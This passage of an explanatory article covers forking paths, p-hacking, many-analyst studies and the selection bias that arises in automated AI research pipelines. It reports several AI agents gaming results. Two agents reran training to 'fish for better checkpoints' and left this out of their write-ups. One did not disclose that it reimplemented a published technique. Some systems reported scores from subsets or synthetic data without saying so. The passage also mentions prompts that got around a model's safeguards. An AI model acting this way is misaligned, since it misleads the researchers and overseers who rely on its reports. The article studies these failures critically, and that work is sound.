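| Three conditions, with the freedom to report any two or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two kinds together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Even at the stricter 1% threshold, all four kinds together produced false positives in 21.5% of the samples. A researcher who only checks repeatedly, starting with ten people per group and testing again after adding one more to each group, up to 50 per group, gets a false positive 22% of the time.

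These figures describe fishing, because the simulated researcher tries every analysis and succeeds if any of them works. They are upper limits for a researcher who runs only one test, chosen from the same options based on the data.

The article's simulations give the chance of a significant result when there is no effect. The share of significant results that are false also depends on how many of the tested effects are real. If 80% were real and 95% of those reached significance, only about 14% of significant results would be false, even if every researcher used all four kinds of flexibility. The simulations therefore do not show that most published results could be false positives. According to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), the article shook mainstream psychology because it suggested they could be.

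### P-hacking, fraud and publication bias

In p-hacking, a researcher tries several analyses and reports one that gives a favourable result. This need not be dishonest. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity about how to analyse the data, combined with the wish for a significant result, which makes it easy to believe that the analysis that worked was also the right one. A complete record of the work would include the other analyses. In a forking-paths study, even a complete record may contain only one analysis, because the researcher would have run the others only if the data had been different.

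Fraud involves a false statement, such as invented data or a result that no analysis produced. With forking paths, the data can be genuine, the calculation correct and the description of it accurate.

Publication bias is selection between studies. Suppose 20 teams each run one prespecified test of an effect that does not exist. On average, one will get a significant result, and if journals publish only that one, the literature will be wrong even though no team made a mistake. Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors disclose all their measures, conditions and exclusions, but acknowledged that this would not reveal unpublished studies.

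### Many analysts, one dataset

Ordinary studies do not show how many other analyses the researchers would have found acceptable. Many-analyst studies give an idea of the number by having many teams use the same data to answer the same question. According to *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, the key idea of this design is that a wider spread of answers means more uncertainty and makes any single finding less credible.

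Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates, expressed as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant positive relationship, and nine did not.

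The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their statistical expertise, their initial beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods each explained little of the spread. But the full range exaggerates the disagreement. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were very imprecise, and the confidence interval of the highest ran from 0.11 to 78.66. Without those two, the highest estimate is 1.71. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The project nevertheless became a standard reference in debates about the low credibility of social science, as Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) note in their critical reanalysis, *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*

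In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about risky gambles. Each team reported whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams reported a significant result. For three others only 5.7% did, and for the remaining five between 21.4% and 37.1% did. On average across the hypotheses, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% if they had split evenly.

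For each of the nine hypotheses, at least four teams reported a significant result, so a researcher who wanted a positive answer could have found a method already in use that gave one. The teams' underlying brain maps agreed more than their yes-or-no answers did, and combining the maps across teams produced a significant consensus about which regions were active. Much of the disagreement therefore arose late in the analysis, when teams used similar maps to decide whether each hypothesis was supported.

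The researchers also set up markets in which people in the field could bet on how many teams would report each result. The traders, even those who had analysed the data themselves, expected too many significant findings.

The widest disagreement came from a social science study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), which asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using surveys from 31 countries. The organisers promised every participant co-authorship whatever the result, to remove the incentive to find something striking. Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 statistical models. Just over half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 16.9% were significantly positive.

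The teams' conclusions also varied. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, for a total of 89. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12. Breznau and colleagues tried to explain the numerical results using 107 common features of the analyses and the teams, such as the choice of model and the analysts' experience, but 95.2% of the variation remained unexplained.

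Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The data included at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, in areas as different as pensions, housing and unemployment. An effect on support in one area need not imply an effect in another. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They had not been looking for the best test of the hypothesis.

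Engzell's objection means that part of the spread reflects different readings of the question, so the spread overstates how much experts would disagree about a precise question. The objection is less reassuring about forking paths, because a researcher with a vague hypothesis can choose a reading after seeing the data.

Agreement is sometimes much higher. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* compared 38 sets of results from another brain-imaging method. At least 80% of the research teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group. A large study published in *Nature* in April 2026 found that reanalyses of observational studies diverged more than reanalyses of experiments. Experienced analysts were as likely as others to reach divergent results, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed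 as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*.

### Preregistration

Preregistering a study means recording the plan for collecting and analysing the data before seeing them. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the analysis choices change from φ(y), which depends on the data, to a fixed φ, so the p-value regains its usual meaning.

The main criticism, which Gelman and Loken make themselves, is that researchers often learn what to ask by looking at the data. They say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance, and that preregistration would mean little for public election data they already know well. They do not want "demands of statistical purity to strait-jacket our science."

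Defenders of preregistration usually reply that it leaves researchers free to explore, as long as they label the results as exploratory and confirm them on new data. Gelman and Loken recommend this confirmation where new data are easy to get, and the new data then serve the same purpose as a held-out test set. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large and significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task, then repeated the experiment before publishing, with a new sample and a fixed plan. If the first estimate had been right, the second experiment would have had a better than 99% chance of reaching significance, but its result was not significant (p = 0.59).

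Political scientists who study wars or financial crises cannot collect new data on request. For such fields, Gelman and Loken suggest analysing all the relevant comparisons together instead of picking out the significant ones. One way is to use a multilevel model, which estimates many effects jointly and pulls extreme estimates towards the average. They concede that such models are not always easy to apply.

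Preregistration does not make different analysts agree. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that their 29 teams could all have preregistered their analyses and still reached different answers. Breznau's teams submitted their plans before running their models, and their results still varied widely. A plan stops a researcher from choosing an analysis after seeing the result, but another competent researcher might have written a different plan.

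### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis addresses that second problem. The researcher lists the reasonable options at each decision, runs every combination and reports all the results. For example, three ways of treating extreme values, two outcome measures, four sets of control variables and two statistical models make 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 analyses. If 46 of them support the same conclusion, it hardly depends on these choices. If only five support it, a paper that reports one of the five is misleading, even if its method is sensible. Above all, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommended analysing data with several methods, preferably using more than one team.

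The main criticism of multiverse analysis is that its result depends on which analyses are included. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states that a multiverse analysis assumes all its methods are correct. In the brain-imaging project, four teams used models that failed to separate the response to a potential gain from the brain's general activity during the task. For two of the hypotheses, their maps showed the opposite pattern to those of most other teams. Including these models in a multiverse would mean treating a mistake as a reasonable difference of opinion. Someone could also add poor analyses to make a solid result look fragile.

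As a remedy, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues propose testing each method on simulated data to see whether it finds the known answer. Publishing the list of methods also helps, because a reader who rejects one can leave it out and see whether the conclusion changes.

The list can also be too short. Breznau and colleagues note that a simulated multiverse usually starts from one team's way of working and may miss what other teams would do. In their simulation of 2,304 models, 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variation in the results. The choices they recorded from real teams explained far less, which suggests that the teams also differed in ways nobody had thought to list. Recruiting many analysts captures more of these differences, but it takes far more time and people.

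All the analyses in a multiverse also use the same data, so they share any flaws in how it was measured. Gelman and Loken discuss a study that claimed to link men's upper-body strength to their political views, although the researchers had measured only the men's arm circumference. Analyzing that data in 48 ways would not have provided a direct measure of strength.

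## Forking paths and selection in automated pipelines

A human researcher usually carries out one analysis and can only guess what the alternatives would have shown. An automated pipeline is designed to run many variants of an experiment, score them and write its paper about the one with the best score. Version 2 of The AI Scientist could make up to 57 attempts for a single paper under the budget that Sakana's team set for its workshop papers.

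A pipeline that tries many experiments and reports the best result is doing what Gelman and Loken call fishing. Its later experiments also depend on its earlier results, so with different data it would have run different experiments. Both are part of how these systems search for working methods, but the best score tends to overstate how good the selected method is.

### The best of many runs

Suppose a pipeline tries 20 methods that are all equally good. Each has a true accuracy of 80%, and chance moves the measured scores up or down with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is about the noise that a test set of 1,600 questions produces. The expected best score is

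80% + e₂₀ × 1 point

where e₂₀ is the average value of the largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87. The pipeline will therefore report about 81.9% on average, although no method is better than 80%. The inflation keeps growing with the number of runs, but more and more slowly:

| Runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 81.2% |
| 20 | 81.9% |
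| 100 | 82.5% |
| 1,000 | 83.2% |

Comparing the best of 20 new methods with a baseline makes selection bias worse if the pipeline runs the baseline only once. If the baseline and the new methods are all equally good, each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the best new method beats the baseline 20 times out of 21, or about 95% of the time.

The expected scores in the table assume independent noise. If the methods tend to fail on the same test questions, so that their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score among 20 methods is 81.3%.

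Real methods also differ in quality, so a search usually finds some real improvement. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points around 80%, the highest-scoring of 20 variants will score about 84.2% and have a true accuracy of about 83.3%, so most of the gain is real. If the standard deviation is only half a point, the winner will score about 82.1% but have a true accuracy of about 80.4%, so about four fifths of the apparent gain is noise. Selection is therefore most misleading when the variants hardly differ, as they often do when a pipeline is tuning a method that doesn't work.

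### Controlled tests of two systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether AI scientist systems make favourable choices of this kind in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They examined Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist. Agent Laboratory is an open-source system that plans a study, prepares data, runs experiments and writes a report, with as much or as little human feedback as the user wants. Version 2 of The AI Scientist used OpenAI's o3-mini for coding, so the results describe systems built on much weaker models than those of late 2026.

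Well-known benchmarks would have confused the results, because a language model may remember their published answers or choose them for their popularity. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, that had not appeared on the internet. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A row counts as "accept" if it meets every condition in a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red", and as "reject" otherwise. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they controlled each dataset's difficulty and noise level.

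**Choosing datasets.** The researchers made 20 datasets in five tiers of difficulty, hid their identities behind random five-letter codes and shuffled their order in every run. They asked each system to pick four. In the main condition, the system also saw a reference score for each dataset, presented as the best existing result, and these scores were higher for easier datasets.

Agent Laboratory explicitly chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Random selection would do that about once in 4,845 tries. Without the reference scores, the figure was still 79.6%. Because the list was in random order, this habit did not favour easy datasets, but it wasn't a reasoned choice either.

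Version 2 of The AI Scientist did choose easier datasets more often when it was shown the reference scores. The easiest tier's share of its choices rose from 18.0% without the scores, close to the 20% that an even spread would give, to 47.1% with them. The share of the two hardest tiers fell from 41.5% to 24.9%. Only about a third of its 1,000 research ideas in each condition named any datasets, so these percentages cover a minority of its plans.

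The system made these choices before running any experiments, so it was not selecting on its own results, but the effect on the conclusion is much the same. An average over four mostly easy datasets gives little evidence about performance on the hard ones, and a reader who is not told about the other 16 datasets cannot notice the problem.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether a program had looked at the test data by flipping 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Even a program that had worked out the hidden rule perfectly could then score only about 80% or 70% on the test set. A clearly higher score would suggest that the program had seen the test labels.

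They found no such peeking in 20 runs of either system, but some scores were too high because the system had used only part of the data or a dataset of its own. Agent Laboratory once reported 71.0% where the ceiling was 70%, because it had evaluated its method on only part of the data. In another run it created a synthetic dataset, with faster training or prototyping logged as the reason. Neither paper mentioned the change. Version 2 of The AI Scientist used a subset or a dataset of its own in five runs, three of which reported 100% accuracy and one 97.5%. Its papers sometimes did not disclose this.

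Developing a program on a small sample or testing it on artificial data is ordinary practice, and a reviewer who saw only that step would probably approve it. The conclusion becomes invalid later, when the paper reports a score from the sample or artificial data as a score on the dataset the user supplied.

**Choosing a metric.** This test needed two equally reasonable measures that could disagree. The researchers defined *shape-weighted accuracy*, which weights each correct answer by the number of different shapes in the row, and *colour-weighted accuracy*, which does the same for colours. They then corrupted the labels of some test items to make one measure lower than the other. When the noise targeted rows with many shapes, a simple baseline program scored 68.0% on the shape measure and 71.5% on the colour measure. When it targeted rows with many colours, the program scored 66.6% on the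 shape measure and 61.6% on the colour measure.

Agent Laboratory mostly chose which measures to report based on the order in which the instructions listed them, rather than on which was higher. When the shape measure came first, the system reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure was lower. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. Its logs show that it made the choice while planning, before it had results.

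Version 2 of The AI Scientist often reported both measures, but in 16 of 40 runs it used neither and substituted others, such as training loss or a measure it had devised itself. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system. An arbitrary choice of metric still allows selection, since a person who runs the system several times can keep the run with the best result.

**Choosing which result to report.** The last experiment found the clearest bias. The researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 research projects. The candidates ranked consistently, so the one with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. The researchers showed the candidates to the component that chooses which one to develop or report. Then they reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else, which gave the best test score to the candidate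 with the worst training and validation scores. A component that did not use test scores would choose the same candidates as before.

| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory: original | Agent Laboratory: reversed | AI Scientist v2: original | AI Scientist v2: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
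| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. Version 2 never chose the bottom candidate in the original condition, but chose it in almost half the trials after the swap. The effect was weaker in Agent Laboratory, which scores each candidate separately, whereas version 2 compares all five at once.

The systems' choices make some sense, because a method that does well in training and badly on new data has probably overfitted. But the paper then presents the test score as if it had not affected the choice.

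The experiment shows that the systems select on test scores, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates the scores. On the researchers' test set of 10,000 items, sampling noise at 80% accuracy is only 0.4 points, so choosing the best of five equally good methods would add about half a point. On a test set of 500 items, it would add about two points. The inflation therefore depends on details that a paper may not highlight, above all the number of candidates.

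### Agents that keep their best reruns

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the selection was part of the software. A general coding agent has no built-in rule for picking a winner, but it can decide to pick one. Two leading agents of 2026 did so in InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a task in which each agent had to invent a new post-training technique (a way to improve a language model after its main training) that beat a strong existing baseline. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It came from a recent paper that the agents had not seen.

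Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human researchers' gain, apparently because Sol copied earlier methods it had access to. The technique also slowed training. After Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, 15% of the gain remained.

When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score through random variation. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's did not mention them.

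*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents kept the best result for each dataset separately. This inflates an average more than choosing one run for all the datasets does. Suppose an agent makes five equally good runs and tests each on four datasets, with one point of independent noise in every score. If it picks the run with the highest average, that average will be about 0.6 points too high. If it takes the highest score on each dataset across the runs, the average will be about 1.2 points too high, and no single run will have achieved it.

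Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The conclusion is equally unsupported in each case, but the remedy would differ. An agent that doesn't understand selection might need only an instruction, but an agent that recognises it and continues anyway would need more than an explanation.

InnovationEval has so far covered one research problem, which is too little to show how common this is. Testing newer models did not answer that question, because they had probably seen the target paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing the paper's technique, which its write-up never mentioned. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several negative experiments, and neither model fully solved the task.

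Other agents have handled noise well. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that was training a model to follow instructions more precisely. The untrained model passed 47.3% of the test. After one round of training, it passed 52% of a quick check on 50 prompts, but the standard error was seven points. The agent switched to the full set of 541 prompts, which cut the standard error to 2.1 points, and found that its training had made the model worse. It then looked for the fault in its training method.

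Heavy selection can also produce a sound result if the winner is then tested on fresh data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce unwanted behaviour in a language model, such as deception or flattery. They openly tried to improve scores on public benchmarks, and this kind of search inflates the winner's score. But the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in conversations designed to provoke the behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The additional tests make it much less likely that the agents' methods did well on the public benchmarks only by luck.

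### One dataset, many AI analysts

Outside machine learning there is often no accuracy score to maximise, so an agent that analyses a survey faces the same open choices as a human analyst. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that the same model, given the same prompt and settings, can produce different results from run to run, although it covered only one task and did not let the models revise their code.

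In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran a many-analyst study with AI agents as the analysts. The three datasets were the football data from Silberzahn and colleagues' project, data from a trial of how AI assistance affects programmers' speed, and American election surveys. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate for each dataset, and agents based on four language models then produced 4,946 analyses in total. A separate model read the full transcript of every run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented output or an estimate of the wrong quantity.

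The analyses that passed still disagreed. The hypothesis for the election surveys was that people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely. Estimates of the effect ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which control variables to use and whether to pool survey years.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible, told others that it was plausible, and encouraged some to look for analyses that would support it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking instructions by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. The auditing model rejected as invalid 53% to 57% of the runs with instructions to seek confirmation, compared with 21% to 23%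 of the others, but excluding the rejected runs did not eliminate the shift in conclusions.

Suggesting that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found a stronger effect of belief. Each agent was given a short paragraph stating a view, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and was told to analyse the data rigorously. None was asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and chose one of the 100 models to report.

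One of Miao and colleagues' four questions used the immigration data that Breznau and colleagues had given to human teams. Among 42 of those teams, estimates from researchers who favoured immigration and those who opposed it differed by 0.028 on average. The two groups of agents differed by 0.020, or 72% as much. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and people's attitudes, and the agents' estimates still differed by 0.008 in the direction of their assigned beliefs.

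The record of all 100 models shows that the two groups got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap widened as each agent used what it had seen to decide what to try next, and again when it chose its final model. For example, two agents found essentially the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare, and responded in different ways that would each look reasonable in a published paper. The agent with the anti-immigration view took the association as evidence for the hypothesis, while the other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and decided to adjust for them.

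The number of models may explain why belief mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. An agent that has to produce 100 results and pick one has far more room to follow a preference. Freedom to choose what to estimate is a less likely explanation, because Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps after specifying the quantity to estimate in advance.

Reviewers could not solve the problem by rejecting bad analyses. A reviewing model found no major error in 137 of the 160 final reports and passed the opposing sides at similar rates. Miao and colleagues also asked three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields to review each of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three approved 31 of them. These experts agreed only loosely, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their approval is therefore only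 weak evidence of quality, but nothing in the reviews suggests that one side did worse work.

### Agents that are asked to p-hack

A user can also ask outright for a favourable result. Miao and colleagues cite two studies in which prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards led agents to inflate their estimates, but a hint about the desired direction had only a modest effect.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) had Claude Code and Codex analyse whether immigration reduces support for social policy, with 20 runs each. In one condition, the prompt told them to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that most closely matched the hypothesis.

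According to *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post about coding agents, the share of verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates barely changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, and chance could explain both increases. The rules for turning estimates into a verdict changed more. One run of Claude Code dropped a test that its own plan required, and another counted a result with p = 0.10 in favour of the hypothesis. Codex used a rule under which either of two significant results was enough in five runs, up from one.

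This fork comes after all the calculations, so someone who reran the code would reproduce every number and might never notice that the standard for success had changed.

### More forks, and a record of them

Researchers have long been able to try many analyses and select among the results, but automation makes this much cheaper. Each analysis by Miao and colleagues included 100 models, took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A human analyst would need far longer to try 100 models, and fatigue alone would limit the search.

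*The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves that if a researcher can keep testing specifications until one is significant, and never publishes a failure before then, the information in a significant result falls toward zero as the number of possible tests grows. Suppose that 20% of the hypotheses in a field are true, that a test detects a true effect 80% of the time, and that it gives a false positive 5% of the time. After a single test, a significant result is 80% likely to be true. If the researcher could run up to five independent tests, the probability is 52%. With up to 20 it is 28%, and with up to 100 it is barely above the original 20%.

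Tests on the same data are not independent, so a real search loses information more slowly. The calculation also assumes that readers see only the successful test. Automated research has an advantage here because a pipeline can record every program it ran, and sometimes the reason for running it, while a person may forget a discarded analysis or never have written it down. Epoch AI learned the purpose of Fable 5's reruns from its transcript, and Luo and colleagues found that auditors caught far more faults when they had the logs and code as well as the paper.

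Even a complete log leaves out the analyses that would have followed from other data. Nobody can observe those when the analyst is a person, but a researcher can rerun an agent from the start on shuffled data, as Miao and colleagues did, and see what it does when there is nothing to find. Repeating this 1,000 times and counting how often the agent reports a result as strong as the original would give a valid p-value for the entire search, including choices not listed in advance. At $1.68 a run, this would cost about $1,700. The method works only if the data can be shuffled without destroying their other structure and the agent does not recognise the dataset and recall the published answer.

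Miao and colleagues propose a related measure, the *m-value*. It compares a result with those that other reasonable analyses of the same data would give, whereas a p-value compares it with those that other data would have given. Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value by having many agents analyse the data and recording every model the agents try. When they applied it to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution.

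That excess could mean that some teams selected striking results or that agents explore a narrower range than people do. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because, as *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out, Miao and colleagues gave their agents example analyses that varied along seven fixed dimensions. In Bertran and colleagues' study, where the instructions were more open, about a third of 1,120 recorded decisions fell outside the researchers' categories, and one of these changed a conclusion.

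A complete log of one run can also mislead, because a user can start ten agents, keep the one with the best result and publish only that agent's log. *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, a blog summary of a working paper by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres, proposes that researchers commit in advance to a whole space of analyses, and that journals audit the record of the search instead of the one result selected from it. This solves the problem only if the commitment covers every agent the researcher starts.

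Testing on fresh data offers protection that does not depend on honest reporting of the search. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had agents look for better ways to combine economic forecasts, logged the search and evaluated the results on data held back until the end. The agents found methods that improved on the benchmarks in the original study. Like preregistration, this approach is hardest to use where new data are scarce. If a user searches again after a disappointing final test, the held-back data become part of the selection process.

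### A literature without null results

Selection also affects what a pipeline reads before it runs anything. AI scientist systems take ideas and background from published papers, and journals mostly publish successes. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used language models to extract data from about 100,000 articles in more than 150 political science journals. Fewer than 2% of the articles that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts.

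A system that searches the literature to check whether its idea is new can wrongly conclude that nobody has tried it. If ten laboratories had tried an idea, failed and published nothing, the novelty check in version 1 of The AI Scientist would have accepted the idea as new. If a later attempt produced a false positive and was published, it would be the only attempt in the literature.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to quantify the distortion with the *null result gap*, which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. In psychology, Chauhan takes the first share to be about 92% and the second to be 36%, the proportion of 100 studies that succeeded in a large replication project, which gives a gap of 0.56. Similar estimates give 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

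Chauhan describes these as order-of-magnitude estimates. They may be too high, because a replication can fail even when the original effect is real. The three fields also have well-documented replication problems, and the gap may be much smaller in areas such as mathematics.

The paper also argues that a pipeline widens the gap in three places. A search for a hypothesis tends to return abstracts that support it, since reports of failure may use different words. A language model then summarizes mixed evidence as more consistent than it is. Finally, an automated reviewer may give higher scores to confident and novel claims, and those scores determine which ideas are kept. Chauhan assigns these effects multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together amplify the bias 2.18 times.

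That number should carry little weight because Chauhan chose the multipliers by judgement, based on studies of publication and of language models in other settings, and did not measure them in any AI scientist system. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, which cannot be a difference between two proportions, and Chauhan treats it only as an index. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use, shows how the effect could arise. A system that retrieved only the earlier studies would find consistent positive evidence and could propose new treatments based on it. A large preregistered replication in 2016 found little support for ego depletion, but that would correct the system only if it retrieved the study and gave it proper weight.

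Automated papers can enter the literature that later systems read. Chauhan recommends databases of null results, tests of whether a system notices retractions, and disclosure of training data. Pipelines could supply many of the null results themselves, because their logs already contain the failed experiments that human researchers tend not to publish.

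## Experiments that do not test the stated question

Some automated experiments cannot answer the paper's stated question, even though their code runs and their numbers are real. This is a more basic fault than choosing the best of many results, which exaggerates how well a method works, although each result may still bear on the question.

A good way to find this fault is to ask whether the experiment would have given the same result if the paper's claim were false. If so, the result is not evidence for the claim.

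When an experiment does not test the stated question, a paper can report every number correctly and still have no support for its conclusion. Only another experiment could provide that support. This problem differs from a crash, which leaves no result and usually produces an error message, and from a misreported number, which somebody can correct by checking the log.

Running the code does not reveal that an experiment fails to test the stated question. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that when an agent writes software, each run of the program is an experiment, because it rules out programs that don't work. But an agent that analyses data about a biological process cannot experiment on the process, so more analysis may only add plausible explanations. Ding and colleagues found that few research agents check whether the conditions being compared differed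 only in the variable under test. Most check that the experiment ran and that a number changed.

### An early test of The AI Scientist

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) reported what they believed was the first thorough independent test of the system. They ran version 1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024, on a subject they knew well, which was how to make recommender systems use less energy. Their template trained a simple algorithm to predict film ratings from a standard dataset, MovieLens-100k, and measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is lower when predictions are better.

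The researchers supplied two ideas and the system added ten. Its literature check classed all 12 as novel. One was micro-batching, a well-known way of training on small groups of examples. Another was an idea the researchers had taken from their own recent papers. The system's manuscript on that idea cited none of those papers, although Semantic Scholar listed them under the idea's name.

Coding errors stopped five of the 12 experiments. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. The coding assistant changed the 6,260-character template very little, adding an average of 529 characters in the first round and 21 in the fifth. Model fees totaled $42, or $6 per manuscript.

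### A method that could not win

The idea from the researchers' own papers was *e-fold cross-validation*, a version of the common *k-fold cross-validation* procedure that takes less computation. The k-fold procedure estimates how well a model will predict new data. Researchers divide the data into k parts, often ten, train the model on all but one part and test it on the part left out. They repeat this until every part has served as test data, then average the scores. With ten parts, they train the model ten times.

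E-fold cross-validation stops early, once the average score across folds is stable enough. Baumgart, Wegmeth and colleagues tested it with five algorithms on six datasets in *e-Fold Cross-Validation for Recommender-System Evaluation* (2024). On average, it stopped after 4.15 of ten folds, used 41.5% of the energy of the full ten-fold procedure and gave a score within 1.81% of the ten-fold score.

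The e-fold and k-fold procedures both measure a model's performance without improving it. The e-fold procedure succeeds if it uses less energy than k-fold and its score is close to the k-fold score. A better score is not an advantage, because the model itself is the same.

The AI Scientist's plan to test e-fold cross-validation by stopping after two, three, four and five folds was sensible. But its code left *e* at 2 throughout, so the experiment could not show what difference the number of folds made. The system also did not rerun the k-fold baseline, so it had no matched comparison. The results still made e-fold cross-validation look superior. Beel and colleagues call this impossible because the method is designed only to save energy.

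Any apparent advantage must have come from some other difference between the runs. A researcher who understood cross-validation would have suspected a bug when they saw the advantage. But the program finished without an error, so nothing prompted the system to fix the bug.

### One second in 116

Another manuscript claimed that its algorithm was energy-efficient. Training time fell from 116 seconds to 115 and the RMSE improved, but the program used more memory. The manuscript did not discuss whether a saving of less than 1% was statistically or practically significant. It also did not explain why a method designed to save energy would make predictions more accurate, when one would expect the opposite.

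Even a real saving of one second would not establish the claim, because energy is power multiplied by time. If the extra memory use had raised the computer's average power by 2%, the new algorithm would have used about 1% more energy than the old one, and measuring time alone would not have revealed this.

The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but it overlooked serious flaws, including missing sections and flawed results. It often objected instead to the use of one small dataset, which the researchers had chosen. It worked from text extracted from the PDF and could not interpret figures or tables. Its rejections were also weak evidence that a paper was bad, because in a separate test it rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted. Human reviewers had rejected the one paper it accepted.

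Beel and colleagues used one dataset, one template, one field of research and a model that is now very old. They mention similar logical problems in other manuscripts but do not say how many of the seven experiments failed to test the stated question. Their study is therefore better evidence of how the fault arises than of how common it is.

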